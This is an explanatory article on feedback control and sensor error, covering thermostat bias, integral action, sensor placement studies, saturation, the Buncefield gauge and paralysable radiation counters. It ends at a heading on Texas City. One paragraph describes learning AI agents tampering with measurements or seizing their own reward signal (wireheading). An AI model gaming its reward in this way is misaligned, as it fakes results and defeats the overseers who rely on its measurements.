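# Controlling the sensed signal instead of the world: when feedback systems optimize their own measurements

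## What a feedback loop holds constant

A feedback control system measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a desired value, and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, autopilots and the pupil of the human eye all work this way. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) traces devices that regulate liquid levels back more than two thousand years and steam-engine governors to the eighteenth century, and dates most of the theory to the twentieth. Engineers like feedback because it copes with unpredicted disturbances and with machinery whose properties are not known exactly. Its weakness is that the system acts on the measurement, which can drift away from the quantity it represents.

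### The parts of the loop

In a room with an electric heater, a sensor on the wall measures the temperature. A controller, which may be a circuit or software, compares the sensor's signal with the setpoint (the value someone has dialled in) and adjusts the heater's power. The heat warms the room, which changes the sensor's signal and closes the feedback loop. Control engineers call the room the "plant" and the heater the "actuator". Anything else that warms or cools the room, such as the weather or guests, is a "disturbance".

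People often confuse two quantities in this loop because they have the same unit and, when the sensor is accurate, the same value. The target quantity is what the designer wants to control, here the air temperature where people sit. The reading is the signal that the sensor delivers, and it is the only information the controller receives about the target quantity. One textbook chapter, *Analysis of Linear Control Systems*, gives separate symbols to the observed variable, which comes from the sensors and usually carries noise, and the controlled variable, "which is the variable we wish to control". Simpler diagrams often run a line from the plant's output straight back to the comparison, which is fine for learning the algebra but implicitly assumes a perfect sensor.

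Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C and it is 0 °C outdoors. Each kilowatt of steady heating keeps the room 10 °C warmer than outdoors, so 2 kW keeps it at 20 °C. Heat from a lamp next to the sensor makes the sensor read 3 °C high but has no noticeable effect on the room as a whole. A constant difference like this between the reading and the target quantity is called a sensor bias.

### The display shows 20 and the room sits at 17

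Suppose the controller has integral action, meaning it adds up the error (setpoint minus reading) over time and sets the heater from the running total. An online textbook page, *Integral (Reset) Control*, illustrates this with a tank in which a float's position sets the speed of a motorised valve. The further the liquid is from the setpoint, the faster the valve moves, and it stops only when the level is exactly at the setpoint. Under the simpler proportional action, the error determines how far the output moves rather than how fast.

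In the room example, the controller changes the heating by 0.05 kW for each degree of error, then waits for the temperature to settle before the next change. The heater is running at 2 kW when the lamp goes on.

| Step | Heater (kW) | Room (°C) | Reading (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp goes on | 2.00 | 20.0 | 23.0 | −3.0 |
| After 1 change | 1.85 | 18.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| After 2 changes | 1.775 | 17.75 | 20.75 | −0.75 |
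| After 3 changes | 1.7375 | 17.375 | 20.375 | −0.375 |
| At rest | 1.70 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Each change halves the error, and the process ends with the display at 20 and the room at 17. Someone who feels cold and checks the display will see nothing wrong.

The running total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the system comes to rest and the heater is strong enough, the reading settles at the setpoint, whatever the particular numbers in the controller. Bechhoefer emphasizes that this result follows from the loop and the integration alone, whatever the details of the system inside. With a weaker heater or a window ajar, the display still returns to 20. However, this holds only for the reading, not for the actual temperature. *Integral control can correct disturbances in electrohydraulic systems*, a trade article on hydraulic machinery in Power & Motion, notes that the accuracy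 of a well-designed system can approach that of its transducer, or sensor, because the loop itself no longer adds any error. The room's sensor is off by 3 °C, so the air settles 3 °C away from the setpoint.

The controller cannot detect the bias from the sensor's signal, even though the heater is now running at 1.7 kW instead of 2. Without the lamp, enough sunshine through the window to warm the room by three degrees would also leave the heater at 1.7 kW and the reading at 20. In a related formal result for loops with one input and one output, Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) show that no servo loop of the standard form can bring the output to the setpoint when both an actuator offset and a sensor bias are present.

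### The general rule

Integral action is an extreme case, and a proportional controller shows what it is an extreme of. Here the heater's power is simply a constant k times the error. Write T for the temperature of the room, d for the temperature it would have without heating, r for the setpoint and b for the sensor's bias. The reading is T + b, so the heater delivers k(r − T − b) kilowatts, and each kilowatt is worth 10 °C:

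T = d + 10k(r − T − b)

The product 10k is the loop gain, L. It measures how strongly the loop corrects an error: a reading one degree too low calls up enough heat to warm the room by L degrees, before the loop responds to that warming in turn. Collecting the terms in T gives

T = (d + L(r − b)) / (1 + L)

With d = 0 and an unbiased sensor, the room settles at 16 °C with a loop gain of 4 (0.4 kW per degree) and at 19 °C with a loop gain of 19 (1.9 kW per degree). It stays below 20 °C in both cases because a proportional controller produces heat only when there is an error. Bechhoefer calls this shortfall by its usual name, proportional droop. The loop divides the effect of a cold spell (a change in d) on room temperature by 1 + L, and multiplies the effect of the lamp's bias by L/(1 + L).

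| | L = 4 | L = 19 | Integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a true sensor (°C) | 16.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Room with the sensor 3 °C high (°C) | 13.6 | 16.15 | 17.0 |
| Reading with the sensor 3 °C high (°C) | 16.6 | 19.15 | 20.0 |
| Loss from a 5 °C fall outdoors (°C) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss from the 3 °C bias (°C) | 2.4 | 2.85 | 3.0 |

The values in the last two rows change in opposite directions. Raising the gain from 4 to 19 cuts the effect of the weather to a quarter but increases the effect of the lamp. A loop that regulates the reading more tightly also transfers more of the sensor's error to the room.

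With the lamp on, the room is still warmer at the higher gain, 16.15 °C against 13.6 °C, because the droop shrinks, but a designer can remove droop by other means. In *Feedback control systems*, Boyd works through a heated plate whose controller starts from a precomputed power and uses feedback only to correct it. If the room's controller likewise starts from a preset 2 kW, a true sensor gives 20 °C at any gain. With the lamp on, the room then sits at 17.6 °C when L is 4 and at 17.15 °C when L is 19, so the stronger loop leaves it further from 20 °C.

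Boyd's plate example also shows that feedback makes the plate less sensitive to its surroundings but more sensitive to sensor error. With a loop gain of 10, a surrounding temperature 5 °F lower than expected cools the plate by only 0.45 °F, compared with the full 5 °F under fixed power. But by the lecture's formula, a 5 °F sensor error changes the plate's temperature by about 4.5 °F. That error would not affect the fixed-power heater, which has no sensor.

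The setpoint and the bias enter the rule only as the difference r − b. A room with a setpoint of 20 °C and a sensor that reads 3 °C high therefore behaves like a room with a setpoint of 17 °C and an accurate sensor, at every gain and in all weather. Bechhoefer states this for measurement noise in general, noting that an error in the measurement affects the loop in the same way as a change in the command. Leaving the lamp on has the same effect as turning the thermostat down by 3 °C, although the dial still points to 20.

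Feedback is still useful because it makes accuracy depend on the sensor instead of the plant, and the sensor is often much the better component. Engineers brought negative feedback into electronics for this reason. The amplifiers in the telephone networks of the 1920s drifted, which made calls too loud or too soft, so engineers built amplifiers with far more gain than they needed and fed part of the output back. If an amplifier has a raw gain of 100,000 and a tenth of its output returns to the input, the overall gain is 9.999. Halving the raw gain lowers the overall gain only to 9.998, but a 1% error in the returned fraction changes it by about 1%. The resistors that set this fraction act as the sensor, and feedback worked well in these amplifiers because resistors are cheap and steady. It works less well with a thermometer next to a lamp, because the lamp's heat distorts the reading.

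### S + T = 1

Control engineers have names for the two multipliers. The sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + L), is the fraction of a disturbance that survives the loop's correction. The complementary sensitivity is the fraction of a sensor error that reaches the target quantity, L/(1 + L). Its usual symbol is T, which in this identity has nothing to do with temperature. The two add up to one:

S + T = 1/(1 + L) + L/(1 + L) = 1

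A feedback loop with loop gain L leaves 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance in the output and passes L/(1 + L) of the sensor's error into it. These fractions are 0.2 and 0.8 at L = 4, and 0.05 and 0.95 at L = 19. They always add up to 1, so a designer who reduces one increases the other by the same amount.

The identity also shows when feedback is worth having. In the worst case for the controller with the preset 2 kW, a cold spell and the lamp both pull the room below 20 °C. The room's error is then S times the drop outdoors plus T times the bias, which is a weighted average of the two. If the drop is 5 °C and the bias 3 °C, the error is 5 °C without feedback, 3.4 °C at L = 4 and 3.1 °C at L = 19. More gain reduces the error, but never below 3 °C. If the drop is only 2 °C, feedback at L = 4 increases the error from 2 °C to 2.8 °C. Raising the gain moves the room's error towards the sensor's bias,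 which helps only if the bias is smaller than the drop outdoors.

The trade-off is usually less severe than this arithmetic might suggest, because the loop gain can differ between slow and fast changes. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the standard approach, which is to make the gain large at low frequencies, where setpoints and most disturbances vary, and small at high frequencies, where most measurement noise lies. S + T = 1 still holds at each frequency, but the designer can choose a small S for slow changes and a small T for fast ones. They remark that one rarely needs both to be small in the same frequency range.

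That works for a sensor that flickers. Suppose each reading carries an independent random error with a typical size of 0.5 °C. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the typical error to 0.05 °C, and the controller has time to wait for the average because a room takes many minutes to cool. But the lamp adds 3 °C to every reading, so it also adds 3 °C to the average. A constant bias has zero frequency, as does the setpoint, and the designer has made the gain as large as possible at that frequency. Integral action makes that gain infinite. JuliaHub's documentation page *Integral action* shows that this drives S to zero for constant signals. T must then be one, so the room temperature is off by the full bias. A filter that removed the lamp's contribution would have to remove all constant signals, and the loop would then no longer hold the room at any particular temperature.

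Sensor errors that change slowly compared with the loop's own response behave much like constant ones. If someone switches the lamp on for four hours every evening, the reading rises by 3 °C during that time, and a controller fast enough to handle the evening cold is also fast enough to cool the room by nearly 3 °C. The same goes for a sensor that drifts by a degree a year. The most troublesome sensor errors are slow relative to the loop.

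Delay limits how high the loop gain can be, even when the sensor is unbiased. Heat takes time to reach the sensor, and if the controller reacts strongly to an outdated reading, the room overshoots, the controller overcorrects, and the temperature swings without settling. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists only two bad properties of feedback: it may cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. Instability usually shows on the display as a swinging temperature, but a sensor bias under integral action leaves the display steady.

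### Powers's claim

William Powers based a theory of behaviour on this property of control loops. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he described behaviour as the process by which organisms control their sensory input. A driver, for example, moves the steering wheel as needed to keep the view of the road steady. In an article from the same year, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), he added that holding the sensor's signal steady also holds the outside quantity steady, provided the sensor's properties do not change. He also proposed testing whether a system controls a quantity by disturbing it and seeing whether it moves much less than physics alone would predict. A cold spell hardly moves either the reading or the air temperature in the heated room, so it cannot show which one the thermostat controls. The lamp can, because the reading returns to 20 while the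 air goes to 17. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) wrote that control systems "control input, not output", so a useful one needs an input that depends strictly on the effect the user wants and is protected from every other influence. Powers reported considerable resistance to the theory as psychology, but for a thermostat it follows from the algebra above.

### Three ways for the reading to go wrong

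Protecting the input from "every other influence" is a tall order, and how to go about it depends on where the influence comes from.

Sometimes a sensor's error has nothing to do with the controller, as when someone leaves a lamp on nearby or a component ages. The sensor would read 3 °C high even with the heater unplugged. All the arithmetic so far assumes this kind of error.

Sometimes the controller's normal action disturbs the sensor. If the thermometer is mounted above the heater, heat reaches it both through the air of the room and in a warm plume rising from the heater. The plume is a direct path to the reading, meaning a way for the controller's action to change the reading without a corresponding change in the target quantity. The resulting measurement error grows with the heater's power, so it is worst on the coldest days, when people most want the heat. The controller is still following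 the same fixed rule, and nothing in that rule favours the plume.

Sometimes the controller selects actions because they alter the reading. Suppose a program that operates both the heater and the lamp replaces the fixed rule. It tries out actions and keeps those that bring the reading close to 20 with the least electricity. On a cold morning, with the reading at 17, it can raise the reading to 20 with 0.3 kW of extra heat or by switching on the lamp. If the lamp draws less power, it meets the program's criterion better. An ordinary thermostat could not find this solution, because it operates only the heater and does not search. A program that searches will tend to find any available action that changes the reading directly, including those its designers overlooked.

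Learning agents in artificial intelligence can fall into this last case. Training adjusts such an agent to maximize a number, the reward, which a computer calculates from readings. In measurement tampering, the agent alters measurements so that they show a good result that did not occur, as when the program lights the lamp. In wireheading, the agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. The program would be wireheading if it left both heater and lamp alone and wrote a perfect score directly into the computer's memory.

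## Choosing what to measure and where to put the sensor

A tight loop passes nearly all of a sensor's error on to the room, so the system's accuracy depends heavily on what the designer measures and where. These choices get little attention in ordinary buildings. Seri, Arnesano and colleagues (2021), in *Temperature Sensing Optimization for Home Thermostat Retrofit*, observe that home thermostat placement is generally based on experience. Bae, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Impacts on Building and HVAC Controls*, reviewed 129 papers and collected 31 interviews with experts and practitioners. They list the number and location of sensors among the questions the literature has not addressed well.

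A designer can take the problem in four steps:

1. Name the target quantity precisely enough that someone could check it with a portable thermometer. "The air temperature at the desks during working hours" will do; "the temperature" will not.
2. List everything else that moves the reading. For a thermostat this includes the wall behind it, the heater's plume, sunlight, draughts, lamps and the warmth of its own electronics.
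3. Estimate each influence. Put the portable thermometer at the desk, change one thing at a time, and note how far the two instruments move apart. Then allow for how much that influence varies over a year.
4. Choose the place, or the combination of sensors, that leaves the smallest error once the setpoint has absorbed whatever is constant.

The last clause matters because a fixed setpoint can cancel a constant influence but not one that changes with the weather. If the lamp beside the sensor constantly adds 3 °C to the reading, raising the setpoint from 20 °C to 23 °C cancels it.

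### Two badly placed thermostats

Suppose an installer mounts the thermostat on an outside wall. The sensor takes some of its temperature from the wall behind it, so that

reading = 0.8 × room + 0.2 × wall

Integral action brings the reading to 20 °C, so the room settles at (20 − 0.2 × wall temperature) / 0.8. The room therefore gets warmer as the weather gets colder. It settles at 22.5 °C when the outdoor temperature is 0 °C and the wall is at 10 °C, and at 23.75 °C when the outdoor temperature is −10 °C and the wall is at 5 °C.

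Suppose the thermostat hangs beside the heater instead, where the heater's warm air adds 2 °C to the reading for every kilowatt. Each kilowatt also warms the room by 10 °C, so the reading rises by 12 °C per kilowatt and reaches 20 °C before the room does. At 0 °C outdoors, the heater settles at 20/12 = 1.67 kW and the room reaches only 16.7 °C. At −10 °C, the reading has to rise by 30 °C, which takes 2.5 kW and leaves the room at 15 °C.

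| Thermostat | Outdoors (°C) | Heater (kW) | Room (°C) | Display (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the cold wall | 0 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 20 |
| On the cold wall | −10 | 3.375 | 23.75 | 20 |
| Beside the heater | 0 | 1.67 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Beside the heater | −10 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 20 |

The occupants can turn the dial to correct the room temperature, but the right setting depends on the weather. With the wall thermostat at 18 °C, the room is at 20 °C on the milder day and 21.25 °C on the colder one. With the heater-side thermostat at 24 °C, it is at 20 °C on the milder day and 18.3 °C on the colder one. To keep the room at 20 °C, the occupants would have to readjust the dial whenever the weather changed, which is the controller's job.

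### Air temperature or felt temperature

So far the target in the heated room has been an air temperature, but people also exchange heat by radiation with the surfaces around them. The comfort standard ISO 7730 therefore uses the operative temperature. In nearly still air, this is the average of the air temperature and the mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, weighted by how much each affects a person at that spot. Someone sitting in air at 20 °C among surfaces that average 16 °C has an operative temperature of 18 °C. The cold wall behind the thermostat chills the people in the room too, so the thermostat's response to the wall is an error only to the extent that the wall affects it more than it affects them.

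Commercial thermostats differ in how much radiation they pick up. Borier, Kazanci and colleagues (2019), in *Which sensor type at which location should offices with south orientated window*, compared six of them in a test chamber fitted out as a two-person office. They simulated sunshine with a heated window and a heated area of floor, and kept the room at 26 °C with a chilled ceiling and ventilation. They placed the thermostats on the wall, at the desk and near the window, at heights from 0.6 to 1.5 m. At 1.1 m, the readings were similar at the desk but varied widely near the window, where the highest came from a conventional wired model whose large casing made it sensitive to radiation. One of the newer models read close to the chamber's reference sensor, and another read close to a globe sensor, a small sphere that responds to both air temperature and radiation.

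Borier and colleagues then used a published relation between setpoint and energy use to calculate the effect of these differences. An office controlled using the highest reading would use 14.6% more energy than one controlled using the reference sensor, and an office controlled using the lowest would use 9.4% less. Nobody metered the actual energy use. The 9.4% reduction is hardly a saving, because in summer a sensor that reads low switches the cooling off early and leaves the office too warm.

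Kandzia, Felsmann and colleagues at TU Dresden ran 30 simulations of an office with different combinations of heating, cooling and ventilation, and compared sensor positions. Every position met the strictest comfort category of ISO 7730, yet in one cooling case the daily energy demand differed by more than 20% between positions. The best position depended on whether a wall or the ceiling supplied the heating or cooling, and in heating it also depended on the ventilation. So no single placement rule can be best everywhere. That includes "interior wall, 1.5 m up, out of the sun", which Borier and colleagues report as manufacturers' usual advice. In these simulations too, part of the saving in cooling came from a sensor position that let the whole room run warmer.

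### One thermostat, several rooms

Most homes have several rooms but only one thermostat, so it measures the temperature of one room while the target quantity depends on all of them. The flat that Seri and colleagues studied in Jesi, Italy, had a boiler, six radiators and a thermostat in the kitchen. In late December the team put sensors in the kitchen, the living room and both bedrooms, and used the average temperature over the floor area as the target quantity. The kitchen was 1.5 °C above that average and the second bedroom about 0.6 °C below it. In the mornings the boiler shut off once the kitchen was warm, while the other rooms were still 2 °C cooler.

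The team then adjusted a computer model of the flat to match the measurements and used it to simulate a year under different arrangements. With the kitchen thermostat set to 20 °C, conditions were outside the comfort limits for 35% of the occupied hours. The designers had aimed for 5% or less.

| Arrangement | Setpoint (°C) | Hours outside comfort limits | Gas per year (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen thermostat, as found | 20 | 35% | 530 |
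| Kitchen thermostat, turned up | 24 | 3.5% | 852 |
| Thermostat in the second bedroom | 21 | 4.0% | 745 |
| Thermostat in the living room | 21 | 7.7% | 686 |
| Kitchen thermostat plus valves on three radiators | 21 | 3.7% | 717 |

In the simulated household, moving the thermostat to the second bedroom achieved nearly the same comfort as turning up the kitchen dial, with about 13% less gas. (The abstract gives a saving of 7%, which does not match the consumption figures in the body of the article.) The new position still uses about 40% more gas than the household used before, because the original setup left most of the flat cold.

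*Sensor Impact Evaluation at Different Sensor Locations in a Multi-zone Office Building* (Li, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shows the same effect. The researchers simulated a two-storey test building with five heated and cooled zones per floor, and compared 54 thermostat layouts with a baseline that had a sensor in every zone. In 31 of the layouts, any zone without its own sensor used another zone's reading. In the other 23, some zones shared an average.

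With one sensor per floor, a thermostat on the north side worked well in winter, because northern zones need the most heat and a heating signal from there was enough for every zone. It worked badly in summer, because southern zones need more cooling than a northern sensor calls for. The report measures comfort by "unmet hours", which are hours when a zone is too cold in the heating season or too warm in the cooling season. Leaving out overheating in winter and overcooling in summer can be misleading. When the researchers added a second sensor to a floor that had been controlled only from its hottest southern zone, unmet cooling hours rose, because the single sensor had kept them low by overcooling the other zones.

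The paper warns about this limitation and advises against using a single sensor per floor where possible. It suggests using one sensor for the north side and one for the south, and adding any third sensor in the core of the building.

### What averaging does

Averaging several sensors seems like an obvious improvement. *Evaluation of thermostat location for multizone commercial building performance*, a journal article by Li, Yoon and colleagues in the Oak Ridge group, reports the largest deviations from the baseline that the group found with borrowed readings and with averaged readings.

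| | Borrowed readings | Averaged readings |
|---|---|---|
| Heating energy | 52% less to 51% more | 3.0% less to 10.1% more |
| Cooling energy | 12% less to 17% more | 0.5% less to 3% more |
| Unmet heating hours | up to 740 | up to 50 |
| Unmet cooling hours | up to 1,200 | up to 750 |

Averaging narrowed every range, but part of the improvement came from having more information. An average over several zones needs a sensor in each one, while a borrowed reading needs only one sensor. A buyer choosing between one sensor and five should expect some benefit from the extra four, however the readings are combined.

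*Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (Mulayim, Severnini and Bergés, 2024) provides the best evidence from real homes. It analyses a year of data from 1,000 American houses with thermostats from ecobee, which also sells wireless sensors for other rooms, and reports experiments in two houses in Pittsburgh. In houses with five extra sensors, the coldest room was typically about 1.7 °C below the house average and the hottest about 1.4 °C above it. A controller that kept the average exactly on target would not correct these differences. The differences also change over time, so subtracting a fixed offset for each room would not remove them. With the air conditioning off on a warm afternoon, the fastest room in a house took 28 minutes on average to warm by 1.1 °C, and the slowest took 80 minutes.

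In the larger Pittsburgh house, which had ten rooms on four storeys, the researchers compared control by the thermostat alone with control by an average of temperature readings. Averaging raised their comfort index by a mean of 45%, excluding the basement, but the room with the thermostat was about 3.3 °C below the cooling setpoint. The index counts any temperature at or below that setpoint as comfortable, so, like unmet hours, it does not capture this overcooling.

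Averaging also tends to use more energy for cooling. Mulayim and colleagues found that in the cooling season thermostats usually read lower than the other sensors, perhaps because they hang closer to the air conditioning, so including the warmer rooms in the average keeps the air conditioning running longer. Their statistical model estimated that the increase in running time per extra degree outdoors was 6.4% larger in houses with one extra sensor than in houses with none, and 17.8% larger with five. These percentages describe the response to the weather, not the total bill.

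They may also overstate the effect of the sensors, because the model accounts for differences between houses in average running time, but not in how strongly they respond to heat. Houses with more sensors tend to have more floors, and a tall house may need more cooling on a hot day regardless of how many sensors it has.

The heating results show no steady trend. With three extra sensors, the response to outdoor temperature was 25% weaker than with two, but with four it was 19% stronger than with three. Rooms also differed less in the heating season, so there was less error for averaging to correct.

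These studies suggest that averaging uses more energy when the original thermostat is in the room that reaches the setpoint first, because the average includes rooms that still need heating or cooling. It saves energy when the thermostat is in the room that needs the most heating or cooling and has been overheating or overcooling the rest. In both cases averaging reduces the worst errors, provided the sensors read accurately. A lamp that adds 3 °C to one of three sensors still adds 1 °C to their average, and the controller has to compare the sensors or use a vote among them to exclude the affected one.

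### Can the controller work out the target quantity?

The cold-wall thermostat gives the same reading in a 22.5 °C room with a 10 °C wall as in a 23.75 °C room with a 5 °C wall. A controller that receives only this reading cannot distinguish the two cases, however sophisticated it is. Control theory expresses this limit as a condition that a designer can check.

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, asked what a controller must contain to remove error completely in a linear system, where effects add up in proportion to their causes, and to keep doing so when the plant's properties change slightly. The controller needs feedback of the regulated variable itself and an internal model, a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbances and setpoints it must handle. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives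 integral action as the familiar example. An integrator can hold any constant output without an input, so it serves as the internal model for a constant setpoint.

The feedback requirement does not force the designer to put a sensor exactly on the target quantity. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, state a slightly weaker condition called readability, which is necessary for robust regulation of this kind in linear systems. Write e for the error in the target quantity and y for the list of measured signals. The error is readable if there is a fixed matrix Q such that

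e = Qy

In other words, some fixed weighted sum of the measured signals has to equal the error. In the heated room, e is the room temperature minus the setpoint. The cold-wall reading and the setpoint alone do not make it readable, because the wall's temperature remains unknown. A second sensor on the wall's surface solves the problem:

room = 1.25 × reading − 0.25 × wall

With the wall at 5 °C and the room at 20 °C, the thermostat reads 17 °C, and the formula gives 21.25 − 1.25 = 20 °C. Correcting the thermostat beside the heater requires the heater's power, which the controller already has, so it can subtract 2 °C per kilowatt from the reading.

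The condition also explains a weakness of averaging. If the target is a bedroom's temperature and the controller receives only the average for the house, the target is not readable, even though a sensor on the bedroom wall measures it. The separate readings must reach the controller. Even with those readings, a single furnace with no adjustable valves can hold only one combination of the room temperatures at its setpoint, so better sensing alone will not bring every room to 20 °C.

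Calculating the room temperature accurately depends on using the correct weights. Suppose the thermostat responds 70% to the room and 30% to the wall, but the controller's formula assumes 80% and 20%. With the wall at 10 °C, the room settles at 21.4 °C instead of the intended 20 °C, though it would reach 24.3 °C without the correction. The formula also magnifies sensor errors. If each of the two sensors can be wrong by 0.4 °C, the calculated room temperature can be wrong by 0.6 °C.

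Exact control is harder to achieve in nonlinear systems. Bin and colleagues construct a problem that no smooth controller of finite size can solve exactly if the plant can vary in sufficiently general ways. They conclude that designers should aim for approximate regulation in such settings.

### Choosing the reading that loses least

If some error is unavoidable, the designer needs a way to compare imperfect choices. Skogestad observes in *Self-optimizing control* that many practical systems, from national economies to single cells, hold selected variables constant instead of calculating the best action each time. A central bank, for example, may adjust the interest rate to keep inflation constant. It cares about the whole economy, but it has no complete model of it and cannot measure every disturbance, so steady inflation is a manageable substitute.

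The method compares substitutes by their loss. Let J be the cost of running the system, in whatever units the designer chooses, and J_opt the lowest cost that anyone could achieve under the same conditions with perfect knowledge. Then

loss = J − J_opt

A variable is self-optimizing if holding it at a constant setpoint keeps the loss acceptable when conditions change. The term describes the choice of variable, so the controller can be ordinary.

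For the heated room, suppose the occupants would ideally like 21 °C but also pay for the heating. With T for the room temperature and P for the heater's power in kilowatts, let the cost be

J = (T − 21)² + 20P

Lowering the room from 21 °C to 20 °C adds 1 unit of discomfort and saves 2 units of heating. Lowering it to 19 °C adds 3 more units of discomfort and saves only 2 more of heating. The best temperature is therefore 20 °C in any weather, but the lowest total of discomfort and heating, J_opt, is 41 when it is 0 °C outdoors and 61 when it is −10 °C. Subtracting J_opt keeps the designer from attributing this increase to the sensor.

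Now give each candidate the setpoint that is exactly right at 0 °C outdoors, and let the temperature fall to −10 °C.

| Held constant | Setpoint | Room (°C) | J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater power (no sensor) | 2 kW | 10.0 | 161 | 100 |
| Reading beside the heater | 24 °C | 18.3 | 63.8 | 2.8 |
| Reading on the cold wall | 18 °C | 21.25 | 62.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of those two readings | 21 °C | 19.5 | 61.25 | 0.25 |
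| Two parts wall reading, one part heater-side reading | 20 °C | 20.0 | 61 | 0 |
| True air temperature | 20 °C | 20.0 | 61 | 0 |

Averaging the two badly placed sensors gives a more accurate reading than either gives alone. Colder weather lowers the reading on the wall and raises the one beside the heater, so the errors partly cancel in a plain average. In this example, when the room is at 20 °C, the heater sensor's error is always twice as large as the wall sensor's, so giving the wall sensor double weight cancels the errors completely.

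The combination accounts only for the disturbances its designer listed. If sunshine through the window warms the room by 3 °C on the milder day but leaves the outside wall at 10 °C, the heater runs less, the plume shrinks and the room settles at 20.2 °C. This error is small, but another unlisted disturbance could cause a larger one.

The comparison should also include sensor errors. If the lamp is beside the well-placed air sensor on the cold day, the room falls to 17 °C, with a loss of 9. Either badly placed thermostat, with its setpoint adjusted for the milder day, would have had a smaller loss.

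## Readings at the limit of the instrument

A thermometer beside a lamp gives a biased reading, but the reading still rises and falls with the room's temperature. Every sensor also has a limited range, and beyond it the reading stops following what the sensor measures, a state engineers call saturation. Saturation is more dangerous than bias because the error in the room's temperature can grow until the heater reaches full power.

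### A sensor that stops at 18 °C

Suppose the room's sensor cannot show more than 18 °C and the setpoint is 20 °C. It is 0 °C outdoors, and the heater can deliver up to 4 kW. The controller has integral action and, as before, changes the heating by 0.05 kW per degree of error at each step.

Control is normal until the room reaches 18 °C, with the heater at 1.8 kW. From then on the reading stays at 18 °C and the error at 2 °C, so every change adds 0.1 kW and warms the room by another degree. Two changes bring the room to the 20 °C target, but the heating continues. After another twenty, the heater is at 4 kW and the room is at 40 °C.

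A proportional controller may avoid this failure, depending on its loop gain. With a loop gain of 4, the room settles at 16 °C, as before, and never reaches the sensor's limit. With a loop gain of 19, the reading stays at the limit, so the controller responds to a constant error of 2 °C by supplying 3.8 kW, and the room warms to 38 °C instead of 19 °C.

The effect of a sensor's limit depends largely on which side of the setpoint it lies. Suppose a room has a setpoint of 20 °C. If the sensor can't read above 25 °C and sunshine heats the room to 30 °C, the reading understates the error, but the controller still reduces the heating. If the sensor can't read above 18 °C, it can never show that the room is too warm.

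The heater can stay at full power for a while after the sensor is replaced. If another hundred changes pass after the heater reaches full power, the running total rises to 14 kW, although the heater can deliver only 4 kW. A good sensor now reads 40 °C, and the error of −20 °C lowers the total by 1 kW per change. The heater therefore stays at full power for ten more changes, until the total falls to 4 kW. Engineers call this integrator windup.

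A reading can also stick at an ordinary value. If the sensor jams at 19.9 °C, the error of 0.1 °C raises the heating by 0.005 kW at each adjustment, so the heater goes from 2 kW to full power in 400 adjustments. If it jams at 20.1 °C, the heater slowly shuts down and the room cools to 0 °C.

A stuck gauge contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the gauge on Tank 912 showed a constant level from about 3:00 a.m., although petrol was still flowing in at 550 m³ an hour. The tank should have been full by 5:20, after almost 1,300 m³ more had gone in.

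The tank also had an independent switch to stop the filling automatically at a high level, but that failed too, as the British regulators explain in the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. The gauge had already stuck at least 14 times in about three months, according to a paper hosted by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. Comparing the reading with the inflow would have caught the fault, but checking that it was within range would not have.

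### A reading that falls when the true value is too high

Some instruments give a lower reading when the true value rises past a certain point. Radiation counters are a standard example. A counter registers particles one at a time, and after each one there is a short dead time, τ, during which it cannot register another. In a "paralysable" counter, as the University of Liverpool's *Pulse Counting Systems* explains, a particle that arrives during the dead time goes uncounted and also extends it. The counter therefore registers a particle only if no other arrived in the preceding τ seconds. If particles arrive at random at an average rate of n per second, the probability of such a gap is exp(−nτ), so the measured rate m is

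m = n·exp(−nτ)

Ige (2026) gives this formula for paralysable counters in *Determination of Dead Time of a G-M*. The slope of the curve is (1 − nτ)·exp(−nτ), which is positive when n is below 1/τ and negative when it is above. Oncology Medical Physics' *Detection Efficiency and Dead Time* likewise puts the highest reading at a true rate of 1/τ. With a dead time of 10 µs, the reading peaks at a true rate of 100,000 particles per second.

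| True rate (per second) | Reading (per second) |
|---|---|
| 25,900 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 36,800 |
| 254,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 45 |

A reading of 20,000 can come from either of two true rates, which differ by a factor of almost ten. Suppose a controller holds the reading at 20,000 by raising the output of an X-ray tube when the reading is low and lowering it when the reading is high. If the true rate rises from 25,900 to 35,900, the reading rises to about 25,100 and the controller correctly cuts the output.

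If the true rate instead rises from 254,000 to 264,000, the reading falls to about 18,800. The controller then raises the output when it should lower it. The higher output lowers the reading further, so the controller keeps raising the output until the tube reaches full power.

The loop can still recover after the true rate passes the peak. At any true rate between 25,900 and 254,000, the reading is above 20,000, so the controller cuts the output and brings the rate back down. If a surge pushes the rate past 254,000, the reading falls below 20,000 and the controller raises the output instead. An operator could therefore watch the loop recover from many disturbances without learning that a slightly larger one would make it run away.

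In a "non-paralysable" counter, particles that arrive during the dead time do not extend it. The formula is m = n/(1 + nτ), and the reading climbs towards 100,000 without falling, so each reading fits only one true rate. The Liverpool notes describe the two models as extremes, with real systems in between. The models agree at low rates, so a test at low rates will not show how a particular counter behaves at high ones.

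Doubling the distance between the counter and a small source cuts the true rate to a quarter, which can show whether the original rate was low or high. A reading of 20,000 then falls to about 6,100 if the original true rate was 25,900, but rises to about 33,700 if it was 254,000.

### The falling level at Texas City

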